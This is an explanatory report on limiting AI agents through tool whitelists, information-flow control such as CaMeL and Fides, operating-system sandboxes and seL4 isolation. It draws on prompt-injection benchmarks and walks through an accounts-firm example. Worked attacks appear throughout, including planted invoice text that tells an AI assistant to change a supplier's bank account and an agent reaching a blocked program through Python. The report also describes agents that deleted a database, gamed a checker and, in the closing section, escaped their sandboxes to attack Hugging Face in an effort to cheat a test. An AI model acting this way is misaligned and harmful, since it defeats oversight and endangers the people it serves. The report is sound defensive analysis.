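| Limits on external tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on which files the agent can reach | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
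| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Distrust of a project's own settings and instructions | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for planted instructions (one product) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each mechanism in this table had its own tasks and attacks, so the apparent advantage of blacklists, which name forbidden commands and allow the rest, doesn't show that they are better than whitelists. A blacklist's protection also depends on which commands it lists. The product gptme has a built-in blacklist that users can't turn off, yet 40% of the attack checks still came out positive, about the same as in other products with no blacklist.

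The whitelist results varied widely between products. Attack success fell from 93.3% to 18.3% in Qwen Code but only from 100% to 95% in gptme. In one successful attack on Qwen Code, planted documents contained instructions to run an unauthorised checking program, which the whitelist blocked at first. The agent finished its legitimate checks, then ran the same program through Python, which was on the whitelist. A whitelist that includes a general-purpose programming language permits almost anything that can be written in it. In another trial, the agent completed the same task without running the program, so the task did not require it.

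Restrictions sometimes improved the agent's work. In the blacklist tasks, some attacks made the agent copy a secret signing key into its report, which spoiled the report unless the restriction blocked the copy.

Skipping confirmations had the largest effect on security. When confirmations were on, a second model answered the requests, so the 29.2% applies to one automatic reviewer, not to human users. Skipping them raised utility by 30 points or more in gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, but changed it by less than 3 points in Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI. In Gemini CLI, utility rose by 2.3 points while attack success rose from 3.3% to 100%.

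### What these tests can't show

Most of these tests use fixed attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned against relying on fixed attacks, because it is easy to build a defence that stops a particular attack but fails against the next, and they wanted researchers to write new attacks for each new defence. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks on Progent, including text that told the policy writer to allow every tool, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. This is encouraging, but Shi and colleagues designed Progent and may not have attacked it as hard as others would.

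Real attackers can also choose which tasks to target. Most of the attacks that beat Progent in Yu and colleagues' test came from two bill-paying tasks, so the average success rate of 5.6% would understate the risk to a firm whose assistant only pays bills.

Tests with simulated tools leave out many of the ways an agent can get around a restriction. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate computer and checks an agent's calls. In trials with two real agent products, the model sometimes also had the product's own command-line, file and web tools, and it used those for the sensitive action instead of going through the gateway.

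Tool restrictions are harder to evaluate on recent models because many already resist the standard attacks. On AgentDojo, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time with no defence and 0.5% with Progent. When Kodathala tested the gateway on the banking tasks, the agents attempted only seven calls that served the attacker. The gateway blocked all seven, but a much less effective one might have done the same.

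A model that resists familiar attacks may still be unsafe without restrictions. Kodathala also gave 15 models eight scenarios based on recorded failures of real agents. The models that completed the full test refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half.

Finally, the people who write the rules usually know the test in advance. AgentDojo has no written security policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote the ones that NOMOS enforced. These policies were short and fairly general, but Yu and colleagues could see the test's tasks and attacks when writing them, whereas the accounts firm has to write its rules before next month's invoices arrive.

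### Assuming that the model is compromised

One way to test guardrails on models that resist attacks is to take the model's judgement out of the test. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) lets the agent make one legitimate call on an AgentDojo task, then uses software to insert the attacker's call. The attack therefore always reaches the guardrail, however well the model was trained.

Muruaga's guardrail keeps a record of the session and blocks forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading confidential documents and then sending a message outside the company. It also checks each action against a description of the task. Across 609 pairs, the results were:

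- Theft of data or money succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the guardrail, depending on the environment, and in none with it.
- Destruction, such as deleting files, fell from 38.6% to 4.0%.
- Manipulation, such as adding calendar events or altering scheduled payments, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

Eighteen attacks got through. In 14 of them, the user's task involved the same type of action as the attack, so the guardrail could not distinguish, for example, a planted calendar event from one the user wanted. The other four succeeded because no rule prohibited reading something and then deleting it. Creating a similar gap on another benchmark, by removing one forbidden combination from the rules, raised the rate of successful data theft from zero to 39.9%.

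This is good evidence that restrictions can work even when the model has been fooled. But the simulation only inserted calls from the benchmark's fixed list, so a real compromised model would be more dangerous. It could try something else after a refusal, or read the documents in one session and send them in the next. Muruaga's guardrail permits the second approach because its record covers only one session.

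In separate runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, utility fell by 13.9 percentage points when the guardrail refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions.

### Over-blocking and who pays for it

The amount of over-blocking, or refusal of legitimate actions, depends heavily on the type of work. In Yu and colleagues' tests, when there were no attacks, NOMOS reduced utility by 5.0 points on the travel tasks, 8.3 on banking and 22.5 on the office workspace. On Slack, utility fell from 90.5% to 14.3%.

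The Slack rules let the agent contact only people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. But users often ask for things like a summary of an article a colleague posted, and the agent has to find the link in a message. An attacker's link arrives in the same way, so a rule that blocks it also blocks the colleague's link. Other designs have drawbacks too. CaMeL, which restructures the agent to control what untrusted data can influence, lost between 3 and 32 points, depending on the model.

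The banking figure is less certain than it looks. NOMOS refused payments in only three of the 48 runs without attacks. In two, it refused to pay a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. In the third, it correctly stopped the agent from sending a refund to the user's own account by mistake. The rest of the lost utility came from runs in which NOMOS refused nothing, and may be due to chance.

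New payees are the most likely source of trouble for the accounts assistant. Kodathala's gateway also blocked one legitimate payment on the banking tasks, a first payment to someone new. If the firm starts buying from a new supplier, the assistant won't pay the first invoice until somebody adds the supplier to the list. This makes extra work for the bookkeeper and delays the supplier's payment. If an outside security consultant wrote the policy, they may never hear about these problems.

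This gives the bookkeeper a reason to loosen the rules. Allowing any payee would end the complaints immediately, and nobody would notice the added risk until an attack succeeded. The firm can reduce the temptation by having someone review refused payments the same day and count how many were genuine. For payments, a few delays are worth accepting to stop transfers to strangers. The tradeoff is harder for an assistant that mostly handles Slack messages, because few people would keep using one that failed at six tasks out of seven.

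## What harm can an agent still do with permitted tools?

Suppose the accounts firm gets its whitelist right. The assistant can pay only listed suppliers, only up to the amount of an order, and nobody has loosened the rules to save time. The assistant can still lose the firm's money, because the harness checks whether a call fits the rules, and a mistaken call can fit them.

An agent that can pay only listed suppliers can still pay a false invoice from one of them. Suppose the firm orders £310 of leaflets from Dunmore Print, which sends an invoice but never delivers the leaflets. The agent pays because the payee is on the list and the amount matches the order. The firm could require a delivery note, but Dunmore could fake that too. OpenAI similarly notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it has authority to take there.

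### General-purpose tools

A short whitelist can also permit far more than it seems to. Suppose the assistant makes mistakes adding up long statements, so someone gives it `run_python`, a tool that runs any program the model writes. This adds only one line to the whitelist, but a Python program can open files, contact websites and start other programs, so the assistant can now do most of what a person at that computer could do. If the bank credential is in a file there, a program can use it without calling `pay`. A shell, which runs typed commands, is just as broad. The agent in Zhu and colleagues' tests used this gap when it ran a blocked program through Python.

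Rules about arguments don't help much with `run_python`, because its argument is a whole program and there are endless ways to write one that sends a file to a stranger. A narrower tool is safer, such as `add_column(file, column)`, which can only return a total. But someone has to build a new tool for each new need, and people give agents an interpreter to avoid that work. If the agent does need an interpreter, the firm has to restrict the computer that the interpreter runs on.

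### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some permissions are dangerous only in combination. An agent that can both read private files and send messages can leak those files, but an agent that can only read them or only send messages can't.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) discusses a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. With one common type of GitHub token, an agent has about 40 tools that work on all of its user's repositories, and 16 of those tools can make changes. The agent needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

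In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names the three ingredients of such thefts: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid combining all three. The last is easy to overlook, because an agent that can't send email may still be able to load an image from a web address, and the address itself can contain stolen data.

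Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes something or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Willison's list covers data theft, while Meta's also covers attacks that make the agent pay a bill or delete a file.

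The accounts assistant has all three properties, and each is hard to give up. If it read only trusted senders, it would miss most invoices, because suppliers are outsiders. If it had no access to the bank, it couldn't pay them. The firm could have it prepare payments for the bookkeeper to release, which is safer but returns part of the job to the bookkeeper. Many useful assistants have this problem, because people want them to read what outsiders send, compare it with private records and act on it.

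Meta allows an agent to change properties during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Parkinson and colleagues propose software to track these changes. Once a tool introduces a property, the session keeps it even if the agent gives up the tool, because what the agent read is still in its context. Any agents that the agent delegates to inherit the property.

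Their proposal also puts a price on getting close to the limit. If the session already has a fraction φ of a forbidden combination, the system multiplies the cost of extra permissions by

s = 1 / (1 − φ).

The value of s is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The system refuses any request that would add the third. The agent sees these costs and can choose a plan that needs fewer permissions. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well this would work in practice.

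A dangerous combination of permissions can also be spread across several agents. Parisel (2026) points out in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that an agent with no access to sensitive data may be authorized to approve another agent's access. Someone who reviewed each agent's permissions separately could easily miss this.

The Rule of Two is a good test for prompt injection but a poor one for other failures. One design Meta considers acceptable under the rule is a coding agent that can change live systems but reads only trusted data. But the PocketOS agent deleted a live database with no attacker involved, and filtering its input would not have stopped it. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

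### How CaMeL follows data

The Rule of Two applies to a whole session, so once the assistant has read one invoice, every later payment counts as risky, even if all its details came from the firm's own orders. Information-flow control is more precise because it tracks individual pieces of data. Software labels each value with its origin and the people who may see it, copies the label to anything derived from that value, and checks the labels before the agent acts.

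CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies this idea to agents. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describe how it works. Suppose the bookkeeper tells the accounts assistant, "Pay the latest invoice from Harlow Paper."

1. A planning model receives this request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or other outside data. It writes a program for the whole task in a restricted form of Python, something like this:

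```
email  = read_email(folder="invoices", sender="Harlow Paper")
amount = ask_reader("What is the total due?", email, type=Number)
pay(payee="Harlow Paper", amount=amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in the variable `email`. The planning model never sees the text.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. This quarantined model can only return a value of the requested type, here a number.
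4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. The label on `amount` shows that it came from an email, because `amount` was derived from `email`. The payee's name came from the bookkeeper's request.
5. Before `pay` runs, the interpreter applies the policy for that tool. The policy is a short Python function that looks at the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. The firm's policy might require the payee's name to come from the bookkeeper or the supplier file, and might cap any amount taken from an email at the value of the order.

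Suppose an attacker has added a line to the invoice asking for payment to Kestrel Factoring instead. The program already names Harlow, and the model that reads the line has no tools, so the payee stays the same. The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning £1,900 instead of £1,240. But the policy would block the payment because the figure is labelled as coming from an email and exceeds the amount on the order.

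Willison's earlier design had the two models but didn't track where values came from, so the main addition to it was labels. The DeepMind researchers showed the earlier design's weakness with a request to send Bob a document, where Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own. The agent then follows the right plan but sends the document to the wrong person.

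Untrusted data can still affect which parts of a program run. If the program pays only when the invoice matches the order, the invoice helps determine whether it pays. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. An attacker can influence which of the plan's existing paths the agent takes but can't add a new one.

### What CaMeL costs

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted attacks, first with CaMeL's policies off and then with them on. The attack figures below cover only the runs that finished.

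| Model | Policies | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Keeping untrusted text away from the planner stopped almost every attack, even with the policies off, partly because in 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs the attacker needs a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but also nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

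That looks like a bad trade, but the test may understate how much the policies help. AgentDojo's planted messages are general attempts to give the agent a new task. An attacker who knew the firm used CaMeL would more likely try to corrupt one value, such as an address or an amount, and only the policies protect against that.

Separating the two models can also make an agent complete fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL, with no policies, on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which a lead agent delegates work to four specialised ones. CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so it needs documentation of the output's exact format.

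CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) counted tokens, the units of text that models process, with GPT-4o on AgentDojo. For the median task, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defence.

### Fides, which plans as it goes

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time instead of writing a complete program at the start.

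When a tool returns untrusted text, Fides stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about the text. It can also read the text itself, but then everything it does next might depend on untrusted data, so the policies block any later call they reserve for trusted decisions.

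Fides combines labels whenever it combines data. A mixture of trusted and untrusted text is untrusted. For privacy, it keeps only the readers that both sources allow:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Bob and Cara may read a price list, and Bob, Cara and Dev may read a contract, then only Bob and Cara may receive an email that quotes both.

The design can also limit the quarantined model to very short answers. Suppose a user asks the agent to add a meeting to the calendar if any recent email requests one. The agent can ask the quarantined model whether there is such a request and accept only "yes" or "no". An attacker can't fit new instructions into one word, so a policy might let the agent read the answer and continue. Zhou and Zhang warn that a short answer can still do a lot of damage. If the agent asks whether a confidential draft has been approved for release,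 an attacker only needs to cause a false "yes" to get the draft released.

In Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Fides reduced the number to 21 with its policies off and to zero with them on. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without attacks.

| Agent | Office workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
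| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the utility lost to the policies, except on the travel tasks, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. Fides's travel score rose to 68% with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. The banking and Slack tasks are harder because in more than 40% of them, the agent has to see what the data contains before it can choose its next call, compared with 10% or fewer of the travel and office tasks.

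### Problems that labels leave open

Someone still has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison worries about leaving this to ordinary users and, after two decades in application security, admits to still not fully understanding Amazon's cloud permission system.

CaMeL's policies also check one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT adds rules about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. The accounts firm could use such a rule to require a ledger entry after every payment. CaMeLoT checks all the paths through the planner's program before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planner receives it as an example and tries to repair the program. The method can reject safe plans, because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times.

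#### Wrong labels

Labels can be wrong when they are first assigned. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, though someone may have shared it more widely. In their tests, they marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a real firm has no such list of future attacks.

Software can also lose track of a label. Garby and colleagues found several such flaws in CaMeL. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text made the value count as trusted.

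CaMeL can also miss secrets revealed by changes that a program doesn't make. Suppose a program sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL doesn't mark `rich` as secret. The program can then email `rich` to anyone, and the recipient can infer that the balance is high. Attackers don't normally write the program, so they would need some luck to exploit this.

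Garby and colleagues built a small programming language, LLMbda, with a machine-checked proof that its labels don't get lost in this way. Their agent, Randori, is written in this language and completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Randori can complete more tasks than CaMeL partly because its planner may decide in advance to trust certain outside data. Without this option, its completion rate with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

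#### Instructions that the user wants the agent to follow

Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. The labels correctly showed that the payment details came from an untrusted file, but the user had told the agent to follow it. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control can prevent such attacks only by blocking the whole task. Fides blocks many of these tasks.

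With policies off, CaMeL sometimes defeated its own design when a user made a similar request, asking it to read a file and follow the instructions precisely. Its planner wrote a program that could turn each instruction in the file into a call to a permitted tool, so anyone who could edit the file could choose the agent's actions.

Agents can't ignore every outside instruction they find. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation consists of such instructions, and an agent has to follow it to use the tool. The accounts firm can avoid some of the risk by choosing its requests carefully. If it asks the assistant to "pay what we owe on this week's orders", the assistant can take the payees and amounts from the firm's own records. A request to "do what the invoices say" lets the suppliers decide both.

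Labels do little to protect the content of a summary. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make the quarantined model write an empty summary, and the agent would still send it. A stricter policy could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent couldn't summarise mail from outsiders.

#### Agents that use a screen

CaMeL and Fides need tools with clear meanings, such as `pay(payee, amount)`. An agent that operates a browser has only clicks and keystrokes. To the harness, a click at a certain point on the screen could mean "next page" or "send payment". A screenshot can mix the bank's own text with a message from a stranger, so there are no separate values to label.

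*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to such agents but leaves out CaMeL's security policies. It restricts how the planner can use the quarantined model and adds redundancy to that model's work. Christodorescu and colleagues describe another approach, ceLLMate, which checks the messages the browser sends to websites. A payment request is recognizable in these messages whatever the agent clicked to make it, but someone has to specify what each website's messages mean.

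### When agents pass work to each other

CaMeL can also fail when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no policies. They asked it to summarize some job applications and send the summary to Julie on Slack. In the database, they planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The first agent fetched the applications, and a lead agent had them summarised. Neither planner saw the planted text. But the lead agent then included the summary in its request to a third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent sent the summary to both Julie and the outsider.

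The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction that the next planner can read and data that it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains something from a tool. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered task completion by 3.2 points, in addition to the drop that CaMeL already caused.

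### Limits that several agents share

Agents can also break a limit together without any attacker. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that delegates a task permitting one purchase to two other agents. Suppose the accounts firm wants one new printer, and its assistant sends two purchasing agents to different online shops. Each is allowed to buy one printer, finds a good offer and buys it, so the firm ends up with two printers though neither agent exceeded its own limit. Similarly, two agents with a £2,000 limit each can spend £4,000 between them.

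The harness can prevent this by reserving part of the shared allowance before an agent acts:

1. It keeps one record for the whole task, which shows one printer left to buy.
2. When agent A asks to buy, the harness checks the record and reserves the printer for A in a single step. The record now shows none left.
3. When agent B asks, the harness refuses.
4. If A's shop reports that the order failed, the harness puts the printer back in the record.

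The check and the reservation have to be a single step. Otherwise B could ask between them, and both agents would find one printer left.

If A sends its order and the shop doesn't reply in time, the shop may still have accepted it, so a retry could buy a second printer. The usual solution is to give the purchase an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so the shop can recognise a repeat. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may change its request when it retries. It might choose another printer model, split the order or use a different tool, and the new request may not carry the old identifier. The harness should therefore attach the identifier to the purchase the user approved. Even then, a different shop would have no record of the first order, so the harness should keep the reservation until it learns what happened to the first order.

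Cancelling the agent's permission may not stop the purchase either. If the bookkeeper withdraws permission while the agent is waiting for the shop to reply, the harness can stop the agent from trying again, but the shop may already have the first order. Only the shop can cancel that order or confirm whether it went through. Until the shop answers, the harness has to count the printer as bought, even if that means the firm can't order another one that afternoon.

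## Can an agent be confined to a sealed computing environment?

A check on tool calls does little to limit a tool like `run_python`, but the operating system can restrict a program while it runs. Whenever a program tries to open a file, contact a website or start another program, it must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox relies on the kernel's ability to refuse these requests. The accounts firm only has to decide which files and websites the model's programs may reach, without predicting what programs the model will write.

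### What the operating system restricts

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, describe a strict sandbox for coding agents that uses standard Linux features. It has three kinds of restriction:

- Files. The agent can write to its working folder, some scratch space and its own settings. The rest of the computer is read-only.
- Network. All traffic goes through a proxy, an intermediary program that passes on requests to listed internet domains and refuses the rest. The list has 205 entries, and a firewall blocks traffic that tries to go around the proxy.
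- Privileges. The agent runs as an ordinary user and can't become an administrator, so it can't switch off the proxy or make the protected folders writable.

Every program the agent starts inherits these limits, and so does every program those programs start. An agent might get around a command whitelist by starting a blocked program through Python, but inside a sandbox that program couldn't reach anything the agent couldn't.

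Inherited restrictions also protect against harm that neither the model nor the harness could detect from the tool call. Suppose the assistant runs a program that uses a downloaded spreadsheet library, and someone has hidden code in the library that sends files to a stranger. The tool call looks fine, but the kernel blocks the connection.

The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic, which offers a similar sandbox in Claude Code, points out that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private files such as login keys. An agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and get network access.

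Developers can also use containers, which give programs a separate view of a computer but share its kernel, or small virtual machines, which have their own kernel. Wang and Zheng (2026) object in *Sandlock* that both take time to start and effort to maintain. Their lighter sandbox adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's start-up time. It can also set different limits for each stage of a job, so the stage that reads untrusted content can run without access to private data or the network.

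### What a sandbox leaves open

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that a sandbox does not give complete protection if the agent can use helper tools outside it. The accounts assistant needs at least one such tool, because `pay` has to reach the bank. A sandbox around the assistant's Python programs does not prevent a payment to the wrong supplier.

A hijacked agent could also send the firm's files to an attacker's account on a permitted website. According to Anthropic's documentation, the proxy in Claude Code checks the site's name but not the encrypted content. Davidovich and colleagues' list of permitted sites includes GitHub and every address ending in amazonaws.com, where anyone can rent storage.

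Their sandbox also lets the agent read almost everything, because its file limits are meant to prevent tampering rather than to keep files secret. Such a sandbox wouldn't have hidden the token from the PocketOS agent. This is a good reason for the accounts firm to keep the bank credential on another machine.

### The cost of confinement

Davidovich and colleagues used their sandbox in Boundary-Bench (August 2026), which measures how much worse agents perform under restrictions. They tested 12 model-harness pairs on 89 programming tasks, three times each, at three levels of restriction. At the open level, the agent had administrator rights and unrestricted access to files and the network. The middle level removed only the administrator rights, and the strict level applied the full sandbox.

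All 12 pairs completed fewer tasks at the strict level and cost more to run. The table shows five of them.

| Model and harness | Success, open → strict | Cost of all 89 tasks, open → strict |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 77.5% → 65.2% | $215.26 → $290.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 |
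| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 |

Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points. Grok 4.5's fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167.3%. A firm that chose its model from an ordinary leaderboard might not expect such a drop in success or rise in costs.

Removing administrator rights caused most of the drop in success. Averaged over the 12 pairs, the success rate fell from about 74% to 61% at the middle level, and slightly further, to 59%, with the full sandbox.

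Seven tasks became impossible at the strict level. Six required the agent to write to a protected folder, and the other needed a file from a website that wasn't on the list. In 13 runs, agents passed this last task anyway by submitting the exact number the checker expected, possibly from memory.

The researchers found a working solution for each of the other 82 tasks, showing that they were still possible. For 50 of them, the benchmark's own solution worked unchanged, and the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. The other 32 needed a new approach, and the success rate on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. A firm can use the same method to estimate in advance how much a sandbox would disrupt its work, by replaying past jobs and seeing which ones fail. The effect will depend on the work and the restriction. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, network isolation and read-only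 mode reduced utility the most.

### How agents behave when the system blocks them

The agents rarely gave up. On the 82 possible tasks, the share of runs that stopped early rose from 2.4% to 2.7%, the share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that ended with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

Davidovich and colleagues looked more closely at two tasks, running GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each at the strict level. The typical cost roughly tripled on both, and almost all of the increase came from workarounds. For example, when an agent couldn't install a program in the usual way, it rebuilt the program from its source code. Agents completed one task as often as before, but their success rate on the other fell from 90% to 29%, and the failed runs cost about as much as the successful ones.

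Agents also kept trying blocked websites. Among runs with complete records and at least one network refusal, the average was 10.5 refusals and one run had 171, although some of these were probably automatic retries by installation software. The agents weren't told about the restrictions and saw only ordinary error messages. Listing the permitted websites in the instructions might prevent some of this wasted effort, but Boundary-Bench didn't test that.

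These workarounds were mostly what an employer would want, since the agents found a permitted way to do the job. But Boundary-Bench measured only how much the sandbox hindered the agents' work, not how well it would contain an agent trying to escape.

### Isolating every agent and tool with seL4

An ordinary sandbox depends on a great deal of code, including the Linux kernel, the container software and the proxy, and a flaw in any of these may let the agent out. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code, and its developers have computer-checked proofs that the code matches its specification and keeps programs apart. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) runs a team of AI agents on this kernel.

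A program on seL4 can act only through capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference to an object, such as a tool or a region of memory, together with the rights to use it. The kernel stores capabilities where no program can alter them. Without the right capability, a program cannot even request access to an object, whereas on Linux a program can request any file by name and the kernel then checks whether the program's user may open it.

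Alhindi's team of five agents does much the same job as the accounts assistant. One reads supplier email, one checks invoices, one approves payments, one makes them, and a coordinator assigns the work. Each agent and each tool runs in its own isolated compartment. The email agent can reach only the inbox, so it can't contact the bank even if an email contains instructions to pay someone. The approval agent can't make payments and the payment agent can't approve them, so a payment needs both.

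Each agent also has its own allowance of processor time. If a hijacked agent floods the bank tool with requests, it uses up its own allowance and the others keep running. A supervisor program can stop one agent without stopping the rest.

### Checking a whole team before it runs

Alhindi fixes all these permissions before the system starts, and they can't change while it runs, so software can examine the whole team in advance. Doing this by hand would be impractical because the report of what each compartment holds is 60,207 lines long.

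The check applies Meta's Rule of Two to the team as a whole:

1. For each agent a, it lists F(a), the functions that a can call. Each function has a label if it returns untrusted input (U), returns private data (P), or changes something or sends something out (C).
2. It draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can pass text to the second, either directly or through a shared tool such as the ledger.
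3. It follows the arrows to find R(U), the agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P), the agents that private data can reach.
4. The team breaks the rule if

∃ a ∈ R(U) ∩ R(P) such that F(a) includes a function labelled C.

Each of the five agents followed the rule on its own, but the team as a whole broke it because both untrusted text and private data could reach an agent that can act. For example, text from a supplier's email could pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and then to the coordinator, which can change the bank's list of payees.

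Alhindi tested this path with a genuine-looking invoice from a supplier's usual address. It included instructions for any AI assistant to replace the supplier's bank account. The instructions reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in 7 of those 23. No money went to the new account during the test, but the next payment to that supplier would have.

The fix was to replace the email agent with an ordinary program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, no part of the note reached any agent. This works only if the team can do without the rest of the email. An assistant that answers suppliers' questions has to read them, so its designer would need to remove its access to private data or its ability to act.

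### What the kernel cannot judge

Alhindi also ran the banking and Slack tasks from AgentDojo on seL4, using the model GPT-4o mini. Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the agent held capabilities for every function, and 7% of the time when it held only those the user's task needed.

A whitelist in the harness might have done as well against these attacks, because they only manipulated the model. Enforcement in the kernel matters more if the attacker takes over the agent's code, including any checks in it. Alhindi simulated this with a script that made every call the attacker needed. With every function available, the script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases. The restricted capabilities blocked 181 of those attacks (73%).

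The remaining 67 used only functions that the user's task required. A capability for `send_money`, like a whitelist of tool names, doesn't limit who gets the money. The kernel also can't detect a false invoice that the approval agent approves, or an instruction planted in text that one agent is allowed to pass to another. The firm still needs rules about arguments or data, like those in Progent and CaMeL, and Alhindi suggests adding them in a separate compartment that no agent can bypass.

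The 7% is also a best case, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solution. Without attacks, the restrictions lowered utility from 68% to 58%. Alhindi calls the drop statistically insignificant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real loss.

The proofs for seL4 don't yet cover this system either. Alhindi ran a test version on simulated hardware, using a setup program that hasn't been proven correct. An ordinary computer outside seL4 passed the agents' messages to the model. Most existing agent software won't run directly in these compartments.

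### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

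The agents were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Their sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and the agents weren't supposed to communicate with each other. But the sandboxes could all reach one shared service for installing software, and that service was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used it to reach the internet and exchange messages.

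About 1,200 agents used the board, by METR's count, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that none of its models had ever solved. Many agents already had the answers they needed to submit, but assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

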